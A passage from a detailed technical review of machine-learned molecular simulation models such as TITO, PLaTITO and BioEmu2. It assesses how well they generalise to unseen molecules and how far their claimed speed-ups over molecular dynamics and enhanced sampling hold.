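The method in *Kolmogorov-Chapman Maps*, by contrast, penalises such mismatches directly. Training makes a single jump more likely to end where two shorter jumps over the same total time ended. A slowly updated copy of the network makes the two short jumps, so the target doesn't shift too quickly during training. Hassan and colleagues also include each atom's momentum in the model, which removes the problem of hidden velocities.

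This penalty discourages inconsistency but does not rule it out. In theory, a model with perfect consistency and correct short-time behaviour would also give the Boltzmann distribution. Hassan and colleagues could not rely on this in practice, so towards the end of training they also penalised the model for breaking detailed balance.

Such a constraint can do harm if it depends on incomplete data. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Giangreco and Caflisch report that when sampling is incomplete, forcing detailed balance on a table of counted transitions usually creates false shortcuts and speeds up the motion. Hassan and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the required balance from the force field's energies instead of from counts.

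Their method cannot yet replace TITO. It needs a separate model for each molecule, and its test of speeds used jumps of 30 femtoseconds, about 1,900 times shorter than TITO's 57 picoseconds. The test measured the average time alanine dipeptide takes to move between states. The times closely matched MD for the three common states. The largest errors involved a rare fourth state, which the model took too long to reach. This state made up only 0.7% of the training configurations, compared with 2.2% of the MD reference. Hassan and colleagues attribute the errors to this shortage of examples, which training for consistency did not make up for.

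### Few examples on the ridges

Weare and Dinner argue that the shortage is worst on the ridges between valleys, where it causes the most harm. A configuration at the top of a ridge 10 kT high is about 22,000 times rarer than one at the bottom of the valley, so ordinary MD data contain very few ridge-top configurations. Even a 208-microsecond simulation of the small protein Trp-cage included only 12 to 31 folding and unfolding events, depending on how researchers define the states. Weare and Dinner conclude that generative models trained on equilibrium configurations are unreliable near the ridge tops, which are called transition states. They add that learned models of motion often lose statistical accuracy over the long times that rare events require.

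This criticism applies to the field in general. TITO partly addresses it by learning crossings from other molecules, as with the propiolamide, but its training configurations still come from ordinary MD, so ridges are rare in every molecule's data.

Weare and Dinner recommend starting many short simulations on and around the ridges instead of waiting for a molecule to get there. This would suit TITO well. Since TITO learns the probability of each outcome given the starting point, its developers could add such runs without distorting what a perfectly trained network would learn. For a class of Markov state models, Weare and Dinner describe a result in which the number of short runs needed grows no faster than the cube of the ridge's height. Doubling a ridge's height from 10 to 20 kT would then require up to eight times as many runs. If researchers instead start every run from one configuration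 in the valley and wait for a crossing, they need about 22,000 times as many.

Ridges also matter for the claim about pathways. Viguera Diez and colleagues infer from the spreading populations that TITO reproduces the mechanism of the motion as well as its rate. But a molecule can have two routes from A to B. If 90% of crossings in MD took one route and 90% of TITO's took the other, the long-run shares and the overall timescale could still match. Maps of two slow coordinates might not show the difference. Weare and Dinner describe four distinct routes by which a pair of insulin molecules comes apart. They also describe a voltage-sensing protein that appeared to have two states when researchers tracked the electric charge it moves. Using a better coordinate, researchers found three more states in between.

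That better coordinate was the committor, q, the probability that a molecule starting from a given configuration will reach B before A. It is 0 in A, 1 in B and ½ at a transition state. A test of TITO could take a set of ridge configurations, start many runs from each with both TITO and MD, and compare the shares that reach B first. With M runs the uncertainty in q is

√(q(1 − q)/M)

so 100 runs would measure a value of ½ to within about 0.05. For small molecules the MD side should take little computing, because a molecule on a ridge usually falls into a valley within picoseconds.

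Viguera Diez and colleagues do not report such a test, so the evidence for TITO's pathways is weaker than the evidence for its speeds. The test would also require short jumps, because a long one could skip over a visit to A. TITO's training data included few very short jumps.

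## Unseen molecules, proteins and bound drugs

The claim that TITO works on unseen molecules can mean that it works on new molecules similar to those in its training data, on molecules larger than any of those, or on molecules in different surroundings, such as water or the binding site of a protein. Viguera Diez and colleagues have good evidence for similar molecules and limited evidence for larger ones. TITO cannot yet simulate the surroundings that matter most for drugs, but several newer models can in part, and some of them use the same method.

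### Similar molecules

The test molecules came from the same two collections as the training molecules, so they were new to TITO but not unusual. Viguera Diez and colleagues checked whether TITO did worse on the test molecules that were least chemically similar to the training set.

For small molecules, they measured distance with the Tanimoto dissimilarity. A program lists the structural features of each molecule, such as particular groups of bonded atoms, and calculates

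dissimilarity = 1 − (features in both molecules)/(features in either molecule)

If two molecules have 12 features each and share 9 of them, they have 15 different features in total, and their dissimilarity is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. The researchers found no correlation between a test molecule's dissimilarity to its closest training molecule and TITO's error in its equilibrium distribution.

The distance between two tetrapeptides is the share of positions at which their sequences differ, so AYTG and AYTS are 0.25 apart. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.043 for test peptides at a distance of 0.25 from the training set and 0.040 for those listed at 0.75.

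The 0.75 is probably a mistake for 0.5. A value of 0.75 would mean that about a quarter of the test peptides differ from every training peptide in at least three of the four positions. But any tetrapeptide has 2,166 others that differ from it in exactly two positions, and the training set holds just under 1% of all possible sequences. If the training sequences were chosen roughly at random, about 20 of those 2,166 should be among them.

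This is a weak test of whether similarity to the training data matters. The supplement describes both test sets as well covered by that data, and the Tanimoto distances were low throughout. A lack of correlation over such a narrow range does not rule out one at larger distances. The tetrapeptide scores are also close to the divergence that chance alone can produce between two samples, which could hide a small effect. And the comparison covered only equilibrium errors, so errors in speed may still grow with distance.

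Many drugs are well outside the range tested. Even aspirin has a ring and 13 atoms other than hydrogen, while the small molecules used to test TITO have no rings and at most nine such atoms.

In the TITO paper's discussion, Viguera Diez and colleagues write that performance "still depends on the chemical similarity between target and training systems", but in the next paragraph they report no clear relationship between the two. Only the second statement rests on a measurement in the paper. Both statements appear in the preprint and the published version. They conflict as written, but both could be true, since similarity may hardly matter for molecules close to many training examples and matter a great deal for a molecule with an unfamiliar ring.

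The researchers suggest that variety in the molecules' motions may matter more than the amount of data. This is plausible, because two molecules with nearly the same features can have energy barriers of very different heights, which a list of features would not show. But it does not follow from the lack of correlation.

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test with SupraTITO, their model of many peptides in a box, by varying the training set and keeping the test molecules fixed. They trained it on 40, 80, 160 and 320 of the 400 possible dipeptides, and tested each version on the same 80 others. The errors fell as the training set grew, even after it included all 20 amino acids. This suggests that wider chemical coverage helped in their system, but each extra dipeptide also added a simulation, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

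Because TITO's errors don't correlate with a molecule's chemical distance from the training set, this distance doesn't help chemists predict which molecules' equilibrium distributions TITO will get badly wrong. Viguera Diez and colleagues add that this distance also gives little guidance on which molecules to simulate next to improve the model.

### Longer peptides

To test TITO on larger molecules, Viguera Diez and colleagues applied the version trained on tetrapeptides to chains of five to eight amino acids. For comparison, they ran a microsecond of MD on six peptides of each length, choosing the sequences at random, weighted by how common each amino acid is in vertebrates.

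The model needed one adjustment. Each jump starts from a cloud of random points, and the right width for that cloud depends on the size of the molecule. The researchers widened it using a rule from the polymer chemist Paul Flory, which relates the average size of a random chain to its number of units, N:

size ∝ N^0.688

Going from four amino acids to eight makes the cloud 2^0.688, or 1.61, times as wide. (The usual exponent for a flexible chain in a good solvent is about 0.588, which would give 1.50, so the published number may be a slip.) Without this correction, TITO was not stable for anything longer than five amino acids. With it, TITO approximately recovered the free-energy maps of peptides up to twice the training length. The paper shows one example of each length:

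| Length | Sequence | Width of noise, relative to a tetrapeptide | Timescale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | STVSK | 1.17 | 8% |
| 6 | IASSNI | 1.32 | 45% |
| 7 | MAECPFW | 1.47 | 58% |
| 8 | FTQPEVSL | 1.61 | 34% |

The errors don't rise steadily with length, but four peptides are too few to establish a trend. In all four, TITO's motion contained more slow relaxation than MD's, as it did for most tetrapeptides.

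The examples come from single 5-nanosecond jumps. If the starting configurations came from MD, as in the main equilibrium test, part of the agreement in the free-energy maps came from those configurations.

Over long chains of jumps, the largest peptides became slightly too compact and their energies drifted downwards, until the runs became unstable. Viguera Diez and colleagues attribute this to small local errors that accumulate with each jump and affect larger molecules more.

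The researchers say that short MD runs can easily repair these configurations. That is plausible for distorted bonds, but a chain that has folded up too tightly may need a much longer run to open again, which would reduce the time TITO saves.

The evidence supports TITO's use on peptides twice as long as those it was trained on for single jumps, but results over long runs are less reliable. This is narrower than the paper's claim that TITO generalizes "far beyond its training domain". An octapeptide like the one in the table has roughly 130 atoms, while a modest protein of 100 amino acids has about 1,600.

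### From peptides to whole proteins

In February 2026, *Protein Language Model Embeddings Improve Generalization of Implicit Transfer Operators* extended the approach to proteins of up to 200 amino acids. The new model, PLaTITO, represents each amino acid by a single point at the backbone carbon that carries its side chain, so a protein of 80 amino acids has 80 points instead of more than a thousand atoms.

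PLaTITO also adds information from a protein language model, a neural network trained on billions of protein sequences. For each amino acid, the language model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sequence. Evolution tends to preserve the combinations of amino acids that a protein needs to keep its shape, so the embeddings contain information about structure that PLaTITO would otherwise need many simulations to learn. They are calculated once per protein and add no computing time to each jump.

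The developers trained PLaTITO on simulations of 4,471 protein domains at several temperatures, 56 milliseconds in all. They removed any protein at least 40% similar to a test protein over a stretch of 20 or more amino acids. This separation is much stricter than in the tetrapeptide test, where most test peptides differed from a training peptide by one amino acid. But it applies only to the simulations, and the language model's billions of sequences may well have included the test proteins or their relatives.

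The main test used 12 fast-folding proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, for which long MD simulations in explicit water already existed. For each protein, the researchers started 1,000 runs from an unfolded shape, made 1,000 jumps of 1 nanosecond in each, and kept the last 10 nanoseconds. They compared the resulting free-energy maps with those from MD. Coverage here is the share of the map cells MD reached that the model also reached.

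| Model | Free-energy error (lower is better) | Coverage | MD data used in training | Training time (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu | 1.31 | 53% | 56 ms | 1,100 |
| BioEmu | 1.11 | 59% | 216 ms | 9,216 |
| TITO, one point per amino acid | 1.07 | 59% | 56 ms | 1,100 |
| PLaTITO, 3 million weights | 0.95 | 65% | 56 ms | 1,100 |
| PLaTITO, 19 million weights | 0.82 | 67% | 56 ms | 1,100 |

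Emu provides the cleanest comparison because it has the same network, data and computing budget as the one-point version of TITO. The difference is that the researchers trained Emu to draw equilibrium shapes directly, as a Boltzmann emulator does. TITO's lower error suggests that learning how molecules move makes better use of short simulations, which often have not reached equilibrium. In a similar comparison that Chen and colleagues ran on their peptides, a model that drew the final arrangements directly was only slightly better than a version of SupraTITO trained on half as many sequences.

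The benefit of the language model is less certain. It reduced the average error from 1.07 to 0.95, but both numbers have a stated uncertainty of about 0.27. Adding embeddings from a model of protein structures made little further difference. Another experiment added answers from a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots, about whether each protein domain was likely to behave naturally when simulated on its own. These answers made the predictions worse.

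BioEmu is an earlier Boltzmann emulator from Microsoft. Its training also included 131,000 predicted structures and about half a million experimental measurements of protein stability, so it is partly meant to match laboratory results. The test measured only agreement with one force field. Olsson and colleagues warn that such a comparison can penalize a model for reproducing different training data. They also say that using fast-folding proteins to represent proteins in general is a common weakness in the field. Olsson also helped lead the PLaTITO work, so the criticism applies to a test he took part in.

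The runs may also have been too short for a protein called A3D. Each run lasted one microsecond, but PLaTITO's own average folding time for this protein was 5.5 microseconds. At a constant rate, only about one run in six would fold within a microsecond. The samples may therefore have reflected the unfolded starting shape as well as the model's equilibrium.

PLaTITO folded and unfolded A3D repeatedly in a run of 120 microseconds, but too fast. MD gave an average folding time of 27 microseconds, about five times PLaTITO's, and an average unfolding time of 31 microseconds, about twice PLaTITO's 14.8. Because the two errors differ in size, they also affect the balance. With only two states, the share of time spent folded is

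unfolding time/(folding time + unfolding time)

which is 73% for PLaTITO and 53% for MD, although the MD times are themselves uncertain by almost a third. The researchers put the high speed down to the model's imperfections, citing the variational principle. The missing side chains are a likely cause, because they can hold a protein in place for a long time and the model has no direct record of their positions.

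PLaTITO does remove one of TITO's restrictions, since it takes the temperature as an input. In the simplest theory, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, a rate depends on temperature as

rate = A exp(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier and A is a constant. The logarithm of the folding time then gives a straight line when plotted against 1/T. Real proteins often depart from that line, and PLaTITO did so too for two proteins between 320 and 440 kelvin. The predicted times were again consistently shorter than the available MD values, so the curve is better evidence of a realistic trend than of accurate rates.

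The researchers also tested four proteins with cryptic pockets, which are cavities that are usually closed but occasionally open and could then hold a drug. Experiments had already established each protein's structure with and without a bound molecule. The researchers ran 100 trajectories from each structure and looked for shapes resembling the other. PLaTITO failed to find the unbound shape in two of the four cases, and BioEmu failed in three. But PLaTITO's trajectories spent most of their time in shapes unlike either known structure and did not settle clearly in the open or closed one. PLaTITO also does not include the drug or the side chains that the drug would touch.

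### Water, boxes and crowds

A version of TITO trained on molecules in a vacuum has no input to indicate that a molecule is in water. Viguera Diez and colleagues also restrict TITO to a few hundred atoms at one temperature, with no explicit water and no periodic box. Changing the force field would require new training data.

The network connects every pair of atoms, so adding a three-nanometre cube of explicit water to a drug-sized molecule would raise the number of pairs almost 5,000-fold, to about 3.75 million. The researchers say that larger systems will need a different kind of network, a simplified representation of the atoms, or both.

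Chen and colleagues described SupraTITO in October 2026. They simulated 100 identical dipeptides at a time in a periodic box of water to see whether the peptides would stay apart or clump together. The simulations used Martini, a force field that treats groups of atoms as single particles. SupraTITO keeps only two points per peptide and leaves out the water.

At the concentration used, the sides of the periodic box would be about 12 nanometres long. A peptide that leaves one side at 11.9 nanometres and reappears on the other at 0.1 has moved 0.2 nanometres, but subtracting its coordinates gives a move of 11.8. SupraTITO therefore predicts the shortest displacement from the present position, rather than predicting the new position directly. It treats the movement of each peptide's centre separately from the change in its bond, so that the peptide's two ends don't become separated by the width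 of the box.

For the 80 dipeptides outside the training set, SupraTITO closely reproduced six measures of clumping, including the size of the largest cluster and the peptides' exposure to water. Both orders of a pair of amino acids were always either in the training set or outside it, so the model could not succeed merely by reversing a training sequence.

Chen and colleagues then varied the concentration by changing the size of the box around 100 peptides, in 22 systems made from six sequences. SupraTITO's results changed with concentration as MD's did, even at concentrations lower than any in its training data, and for one sequence that was not in that data. When they changed the number of peptides instead, SupraTITO agreed with MD less consistently. As with TITO's longer peptides, being able to accept a larger system does not guarantee that the network simulates it correctly. Chen and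 colleagues had only one MD run for each condition. Because clumps can form by several routes, some differences between the model and that run may be due to chance.

Bengio, Raja and colleagues (2026) released *AquaGen* in July. The model generates every atom of a molecule and the explicit water around it in a periodic box, with thousands of atoms in total. They describe it as the first generative model to do all of this for the Boltzmann distribution.

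AquaGen's configurations have no order in time, but for some purposes this doesn't matter. Valence Labs' announcement, *Truly All-Atom Boltzmann sampling with AquaGen*, gives the example of hydration free energy, the change in free energy when a molecule moves from a vacuum into water, which chemists can measure in a laboratory. AquaGen's developers calculate it by averaging force-field energies over the generated samples, which requires the right proportions of configurations but no speeds.

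### Proteins with drugs and other partners

The model closest to a realistic drug problem is BioEmu2, which Microsoft released in November (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *BioEmu2*). It handles combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules, including drugs, that bind to a protein), and places every atom except the hydrogens. *Physically Grounded Generative Modeling of All-Atom Biomolecular Dynamics* (Feng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduced BioKinema in February. BioKinema also aims to predict, in full atomic detail, how large biological molecules move.

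BioEmu2 can predict a single structure, sample shapes at equilibrium, or jump forward in time. Its time jumps work on the same principle as TITO's. Its training simulations included individual water molecules, but the model leaves them out and learns only their effect on the other molecules. During training, the developers randomly shifted the atoms' starting positions by about a tenth of an ångström (10⁻¹¹ metres) to make the model less sensitive to small errors in its earlier output.

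| Model | What it represents | Surroundings | Predicts timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITO | Every atom of one small molecule or peptide | Vacuum or implicit water | Yes |
| PLaTITO | One point per amino acid of one protein | Water left out; adjustable temperature | Yes |
| SupraTITO | Two points for each of many dipeptides | Periodic box; water left out | Yes |
| AquaGen | Every atom, including water | Periodic box | No |
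| BioEmu2 | All atoms except hydrogen, for proteins with ligands and other partners | Water left out | Yes |

For long lag times, BioEmu2 borrows BoPITO's fading factor. Here it reduces the influence of the starting configuration as the lag τ grows:

g(τ) = w₁ exp(−τ/s₁) + w₂ exp(−τ/s₂) + …

The network learns the weights w and the fading times s, but the developers capped s at 1 millisecond. After a jump much longer than that, the model draws from its equilibrium distribution regardless of the starting state. This is right for a system that has relaxed by then. But a drug that stays bound for 100 milliseconds on average should still be bound about 90% of the time after 10 milliseconds, and a single 10-millisecond jump would take no account of its having been bound at the start. Gastegger and colleagues say that the fading should not be read as an estimate of how quickly a real molecule relaxes.

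At equilibrium, BioEmu2's free-energy errors were between 0.7 and 1.2 kilocalories per mole for single proteins, pairs of proteins, and proteins with ligands, enough to change the ratio between two states three- to sevenfold. Compared with the number of states expected in an equally large random sample from MD, the model reached around half for single proteins and protein pairs, and more than 100% for proteins with ligands. A score above 100% is not necessarily a good sign, since a model that visits rare states too often will reach more of them. Gastegger and colleagues note that the free-energy barriers between states were often slightly too low, which would tend to make crossings too fast.

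The timing test covered 78 systems, including protein–ligand complexes. It measured the autocorrelation of the slowest motions in each system, which is the correlation of a coordinate with its own earlier value. In most systems, the autocorrelation after 100 nanoseconds differed between BioEmu2 and MD by no more than it did between random halves of the MD data. Where the gap was larger, the correlation usually decayed too fast in BioEmu2's simulations. The differences were similar whether the model made one jump of 100 nanoseconds or a hundred jumps of 1 nanosecond, so errors did not clearly build up over repeated jumps.

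This is encouraging evidence for motions on the scale of the training simulations. But the standard is lenient for systems that MD itself sampled poorly. Two halves of a run with few crossings may differ greatly, so an inaccurate model can fall within the range.

### Two long processes

Gastegger and colleagues also used BioEmu2 for processes that take far longer than its training runs. One was the closing of adenylate kinase, an enzyme that moves a phosphate group between two ligands, ATP and AMP. Two parts of the enzyme close over the ligands like lids. They placed ATP and AMP beside the open enzyme, each nearer to the other's binding site than to its own, and ran the model in jumps of 50 nanoseconds.

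In the run described in detail, both ligands reached their own binding sites within 3 microseconds. The lid over AMP took almost 30 microseconds to close, and the other lid closed less than a microsecond later. By 43 microseconds, the backbone was within 0.1 nanometres of a closed crystal structure, with both ligands in the right positions. With the ligands present, the protein closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of 50 runs, but it did not close in any run without them.

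The runs without ligands are an important control because they show that whether the model closes this enzyme depends on what is around it. The final shape is weaker evidence. The closed structure has been public since the 1990s and BioEmu2 trained partly on experimental structures, so the network may have learned this structure during training. The order and speed of the steps leading to it remain untested.

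The other process was the binding of a fragment of the protein PUMA to a groove in another protein, MCL-1. The fragment has no fixed shape on its own and folds into a helix as it binds. Starting from one arrangement with the fragment outside the groove, the researchers ran 500 trajectories of about 6.5 milliseconds each, for a total of more than 3 seconds. They began with 1-nanosecond jumps and lengthened them to 5 microseconds.

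The fragment bound in 391 runs, or 78%. In about three-quarters of these, it first formed a helix in an incorrect arrangement. In one run, the helix stayed in the groove seven amino acids out of position for over half a millisecond, then moved to the correct position within a single 1-microsecond jump. The simulation does not show whether it slid along the groove or came off and bound again during that jump.

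The binding times suggest that such traps matter. By 1 millisecond, 262 of the runs had bound. If the rest had continued to bind at the same rate, only about 4 of the 500 would have remained unbound at the end, but 109 did. Many runs may have been stuck in incorrect arrangements. Alternatively, the model may behave differently when it takes longer jumps, as it did later in the runs. Repeating some runs with short jumps throughout would help distinguish the two explanations.

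The longest jumps also went beyond the training data. Nearly all of BioEmu2's examples of motion come from simulations of up to 1 microsecond, which are too short to contain two configurations 5 microseconds apart. The time that two separate molecules take to meet also depends on their concentration. BioEmu2 does not take concentration as an input, unlike SupraTITO, which is given the simulation box. Even a perfect prediction of binding time would therefore be hard to compare with a rate measured in the laboratory.

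Unbinding is even harder to learn from such data. If a drug stays bound for a tenth of a second on average, only about one 1-microsecond simulation in 100,000 will show it leaving. BioEmu2 would have to infer the rate almost entirely from other molecules that leave sooner. Gastegger and colleagues say they have not established how accurately it predicts slow binding, unbinding and folding rates. They want such predictions treated as "qualitative hypotheses rather than quantitative kinetics" until they have trained and tested the model on experimental data at these timescales.

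## What "10,000 times faster" compares

The claim by Chalmers University of Technology that TITO runs more than 10,000 times faster than conventional simulation rests on a test of throughput, the total molecular time that one machine can simulate in a day. Viguera Diez and colleagues report these figures for one Nvidia A100 graphics processor:

| | MD, one day | TITO, one day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
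| Small molecules | 3.5 µs | 11.3 ms | 3,200 |
| Tetrapeptides | 0.67 µs | 10.3 ms | 15,400 |

The headline figure therefore holds for tetrapeptides but not for small molecules. The paper's "up to 15,000-fold" is more accurate. The two ratios differ mostly because MD is five times slower for tetrapeptides, while TITO's speed is nearly the same for both groups.

### How the test worked

For each group, Viguera Diez and colleagues picked a random molecule of average size. They added parallel copies of it until the processor's memory was full, then ran TITO for 24 hours at the longest possible lag time. If that means the longest lag times used in training, TITO made about 130 1-nanosecond jumps per second for the small molecule and about 24 5-nanosecond jumps per second for the tetrapeptide.

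The simulated times in the table are sums over all the copies, so no single copy covered 10 milliseconds. The supplement doesn't give the number of copies. If there were 1,000, each copy of a small molecule would have covered 11.3 microseconds in the day, only about three times the 3.5 microseconds covered by a single MD run.

Many short chains of jumps can be as useful as one long chain if each short chain lasts much longer than the relaxation timescale or starts from equilibrium. Short chains are less useful for following one molecule through a long sequence of events.

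Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the researchers measured MD's throughput, or whether they ran MD in batches too. A tetrapeptide has only about 65 atoms, so simulating one copy at a time would leave most of an A100 idle. If the MD figure comes from a single copy, and the processor could run ten copies at once, each at nearly the same speed, batching would reduce the ratio for tetrapeptides from 15,400 to about 1,500.

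It may have been possible to run ordinary MD faster than the table's rate. At that rate, the 16 milliseconds of MD in the propiolamide test would have taken one A100 about 4,600 days, or more than 12 years. The researchers may have had that much computing time or used other hardware, but they may also have run MD more efficiently than in the throughput test.

The ratio also depends on the MD time step. The tetrapeptide simulations in the training data used a step of half a femtosecond, which is short by current standards. If the throughput test used the same step, increasing it to 2 femtoseconds would make MD about four times faster and reduce the ratio to 3,800, and increasing it to 4 femtoseconds would reduce the ratio to 1,900.

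### Shorter jumps

A jump takes TITO about the same amount of computing whatever its lag time, so throughput rises in proportion to the lag. The main accuracy tests used much shorter lags than the throughput test: 57 picoseconds for small molecules and 250 picoseconds for tetrapeptides. If nothing else changed, the ratios at those lags would be

small molecules: 3,200 × 57/1,000 ≈ 180

tetrapeptides: 15,400 × 250/5,000 ≈ 770

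These are estimates, but they are a better match for the median timescale errors of 19% and 43%, which the researchers measured at the shorter lags.

Some evidence also supports TITO's accuracy at the longest lags. The coverage test and the propiolamide test both used 1-nanosecond jumps, and the tetrapeptide AYTG spread correctly in single jumps of 5 nanoseconds. Long jumps lose little for a motion that takes microseconds, but 5-nanosecond jumps are too long to measure the speed of a motion that relaxes in, for example, 500 picoseconds.

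Even for long-run shares, comparing simulated time can overstate TITO's advantage. Suppose a small molecule's slowest motion relaxes in 50 picoseconds. MD then produces a roughly independent configuration every 100 picoseconds (twice the relaxation timescale), or 35,000 a day. TITO produces one with each jump, or 11.3 million a day. That is about 320 times as many, rather than 3,200, because each 1-nanosecond jump is ten times as long as it needs to be. This case is realistic, since the supplement includes a test molecule whose slowest motion relaxes in less than 20 picoseconds. TITO has the full 3,200-fold advantage only for molecules that relax much more slowly than its lag time.

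### Accuracy against computing time

Users can also trade speed for accuracy through the number of small steps that TITO takes within each jump. Each step is one run of the network, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the throughput. This needs no retraining. Viguera Diez gives one example in the thesis:

| Small steps per jump | Timescale error | Computing time, relative to 20 steps |
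|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 1 |
| 30 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 10% | 2 |
| 50 | 10% | 2.5 |

In this example, going from 20 to 40 steps is well worth the extra time, but the next ten barely reduce the error. The remaining error probably comes from the network or from the limited MD data used for comparison. A chemist who only wants long-run shares can run TITO faster by using fewer steps.

The supplement lists the number of small steps for each accuracy test but not for the throughput test. If the throughput test used 20 steps for tetrapeptides, using the accuracy test's 40 would halve the estimated speedup from 770 times to about 380. Comparing that with MD at a 2-femtosecond step would reduce it to about 100. That would still be a large gain, but the estimate depends on several assumptions that repeating the test could check.

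### The cost of training

TITO's training simulations require a lot of computation before the model can run quickly. *Looking Under the Streetlight*, an October 2026 paper on evaluation by Olsson and colleagues, describes six common practices that let a model match the reported results while being badly wrong on what its developers claim it gets right. One is advertising a trained model's speed without counting the computation needed to generate its data and train it.

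Viguera Diez and colleagues report the size of their datasets and the time they spent on training, but not the computing time behind the simulations. The throughput table allows a rough estimate, in days of work for one A100:

| | Small molecules | Tetrapeptides |
|---|---|---|
| Length of all simulations | 457 µs | 73 µs |
| Estimated computing for simulations | 131 days | 109 days |
| Training the network | 12 days | 12 days |
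| Total | 143 days | 121 days |
| MD that the total would pay for | 500 µs | 81 µs |

This estimate assumes that MD ran at the rate in the throughput table and that the small molecules' mean simulation length equaled the median, 36.5 nanoseconds. It also counts all 12,530 small molecules, although the researchers set some aside for testing.

For a model of a single molecule, Olsson and colleagues recommend calculating how many uses it takes to recover the investment:

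break-even number = (data cost + training cost)/(saving per use)

The same formula gives a rough break-even point for TITO. One microsecond of MD takes 0.29 days for a small molecule and 1.5 days for a tetrapeptide, while TITO's own computing time is negligible. TITO would therefore save computing time overall after replacing about 500 one-microsecond simulations of small molecules, or about 81 of tetrapeptides. Replacing the one-microsecond simulations of the 92 test tetrapeptides would already have been enough.

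The break-even point depends far more on how much MD a chemist would otherwise have run than on how much faster TITO is. A speed-up of 180 instead of 3,200 would raise it by only about three small-molecule simulations. But if 36.5 nanoseconds per molecule were enough, TITO would have to replace almost 14,000 simulations to break even, more than were used to train it.

The estimate leaves out the computing used for development and validation. In *Transferable Implicit Transfer Operators*, Olsson (2025) described the work to the managers of the Swedish supercomputer Berzelius as "final production runs", after earlier projects had produced prototypes and optimized the code. If those earlier projects used ten times as much computing as the final training of each model, the break-even points would rise to about 920 and 160 simulations.

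Olsson and colleagues argue that a break-even number is the wrong measure for a model that works on many molecules. They compare generating its training data to developing a force field, which researchers do once for an unknown number of future users. Nobody calculates how many simulations it took for a standard force field to make up for the work of developing it.

However, they accept this comparison only for models that have been shown to generalize. For other models, they would divide the computing time used to generate the training data among the unfamiliar molecules on which the model has met an error limit set in advance. TITO's hardest test on unfamiliar molecules used 24 longer peptides, six of each length. If all 24 counted, each one's share would be about 4.5 days, three times as long as a microsecond of MD takes for a tetrapeptide. But Viguera Diez and colleagues set no error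 limit in advance, so none of the peptides counts yet under this rule. TITO's data were therefore worth generating for anyone with many molecules like those in its training set, but the comparison with a general force field is premature.

### Compared with enhanced sampling

A chemist studying a slow molecule would often use enhanced sampling rather than plain MD. Olsson and colleagues call the lack of comparisons with enhanced sampling one of the most pervasive problems in their field. They give the example of a model that estimates a protein's folding free energy faster than microseconds of plain MD, but less accurately than enhanced sampling methods such as replica exchange or metadynamics could in hundreds of nanoseconds. The model's speed-up over plain MD would have no practical use.

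Viguera Diez and colleagues used replica exchange only as a reference for TITO's coverage of molecular shapes and did not compare the two methods' speeds. At the table's rate, one microsecond of replica exchange at eight temperatures takes 2.3 days of computing per molecule. TITO could produce its 32 microseconds in about 4 minutes, so it would be about 800 times faster than replica exchange.

That comparison is probably too generous to TITO, because the researchers did not report how soon replica exchange found the important states. High temperatures can speed up a crossing a thousandfold, so a much shorter run might have been enough. If 20 nanoseconds at each temperature had been enough, replica exchange would have taken 66 minutes, and TITO would be only about 16 times faster. The break-even point would rise from about 63 molecules to about 3,300.

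The researchers could settle this with simulations they already have. They could cut off the replica-exchange runs after 10, 50 and 200 nanoseconds, measure how much of the full distribution each had covered, and plot that coverage against computing time, alongside TITO's. Olsson and colleagues recommend this kind of curve when no single computing budget gives a fair comparison.

For speeds, replica exchange is no competitor, since swapping temperatures disrupts the timing. Ordinary MD can be, if the chemist already knows both valleys. For the propiolamide, half the runs could start in each valley. If the two valleys exchange molecules at a constant rate, the expected number of crossings is

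crossings = total simulated time/(2 × relaxation timescale)

TITO's estimate of the relaxation timescale was about 50% too short. An MD run with four crossings would have a similar uncertainty, since a count of four is uncertain by about two. With a true timescale of 1.98 microseconds, that takes about 16 microseconds of MD, or 4.5 days of computing. TITO's 160 microseconds would take about 20 minutes, making it roughly 300 times faster at similar accuracy. If TITO ran for 1.6 milliseconds, as the settings in the supplement imply, the advantage would be about 30-fold. This comparison does not credit TITO for finding the second valley by itself. Running MD for longer would keep improving its estimate, but more jumps would not remove an error that TITO has learned.

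Other classical methods reach rare crossings with less simulation. Weare and Dinner describe enhanced sampling as well established for averages that depend on motion as well as those at equilibrium. In forward flux sampling, for example, the user places a series of imaginary surfaces between valleys A and B. The program starts runs in A and saves the configurations that reach the first surface. It then starts new runs from those configurations, saves the ones that reach the next surface before falling back to A, and continues in this way until some reach B. The rate is

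rate = (rate of reaching the first surface) × P₁ × P₂ × …

where each P is the share of runs that get from one surface to the next. If there are five such stages and 10% of runs succeed at each, only one attempt in 100,000 gets all the way from the first surface to B. Yet 1,000 runs per stage, or 5,000 in total, would measure each share to within about 10%.

The user has to know where B is, choose suitable surfaces, and repeat this work for each new molecule. TITO requires none of this, which may be its main advantage over these methods. But no published test compares TITO with forward flux sampling, or with any other classical method for calculating rates, at equal computing time or equal accuracy, so the figure of 10,000 applies only to plain MD.

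### Four other common weaknesses

*Looking Under the Streetlight* is named after someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Olsson and colleagues argue that developers similarly test their models where reference data are easy to get. The paper presents TITO, Olsson's own project, as a good example on two points. It deliberately doesn't link the weaknesses it describes to particular papers, so it doesn't assess TITO on other points. It came out six months after the TITO paper, so TITO's developers could not have followed its checklist.

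One weakness is that some reference simulations are too short to contain the rare events a model is meant to predict. Olsson and colleagues list MDQM9, the source of TITO's small-molecule data, among several collections that are valuable for training but too short for testing such predictions. TITO's main test on small molecules relied on MDQM9. The replica-exchange runs largely make up for this for long-run shares, but the propiolamide is the only small molecule with a reference long enough to test slow motions.

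Another is the choice of measurements that slow motions barely affect. Developers often report how far each atom strays from its average position. Olsson and colleagues calculated this for a section of a protein that moves between three metastable states, and the result for each state was nearly the same as for the whole simulation. A model stuck in one state could therefore score almost perfectly on this measurement. TITO's developers chose better measurements, comparing relaxation timescales and maps of free energy. They did not report the average time to cross between particular valleys, which would be easier to interpret.

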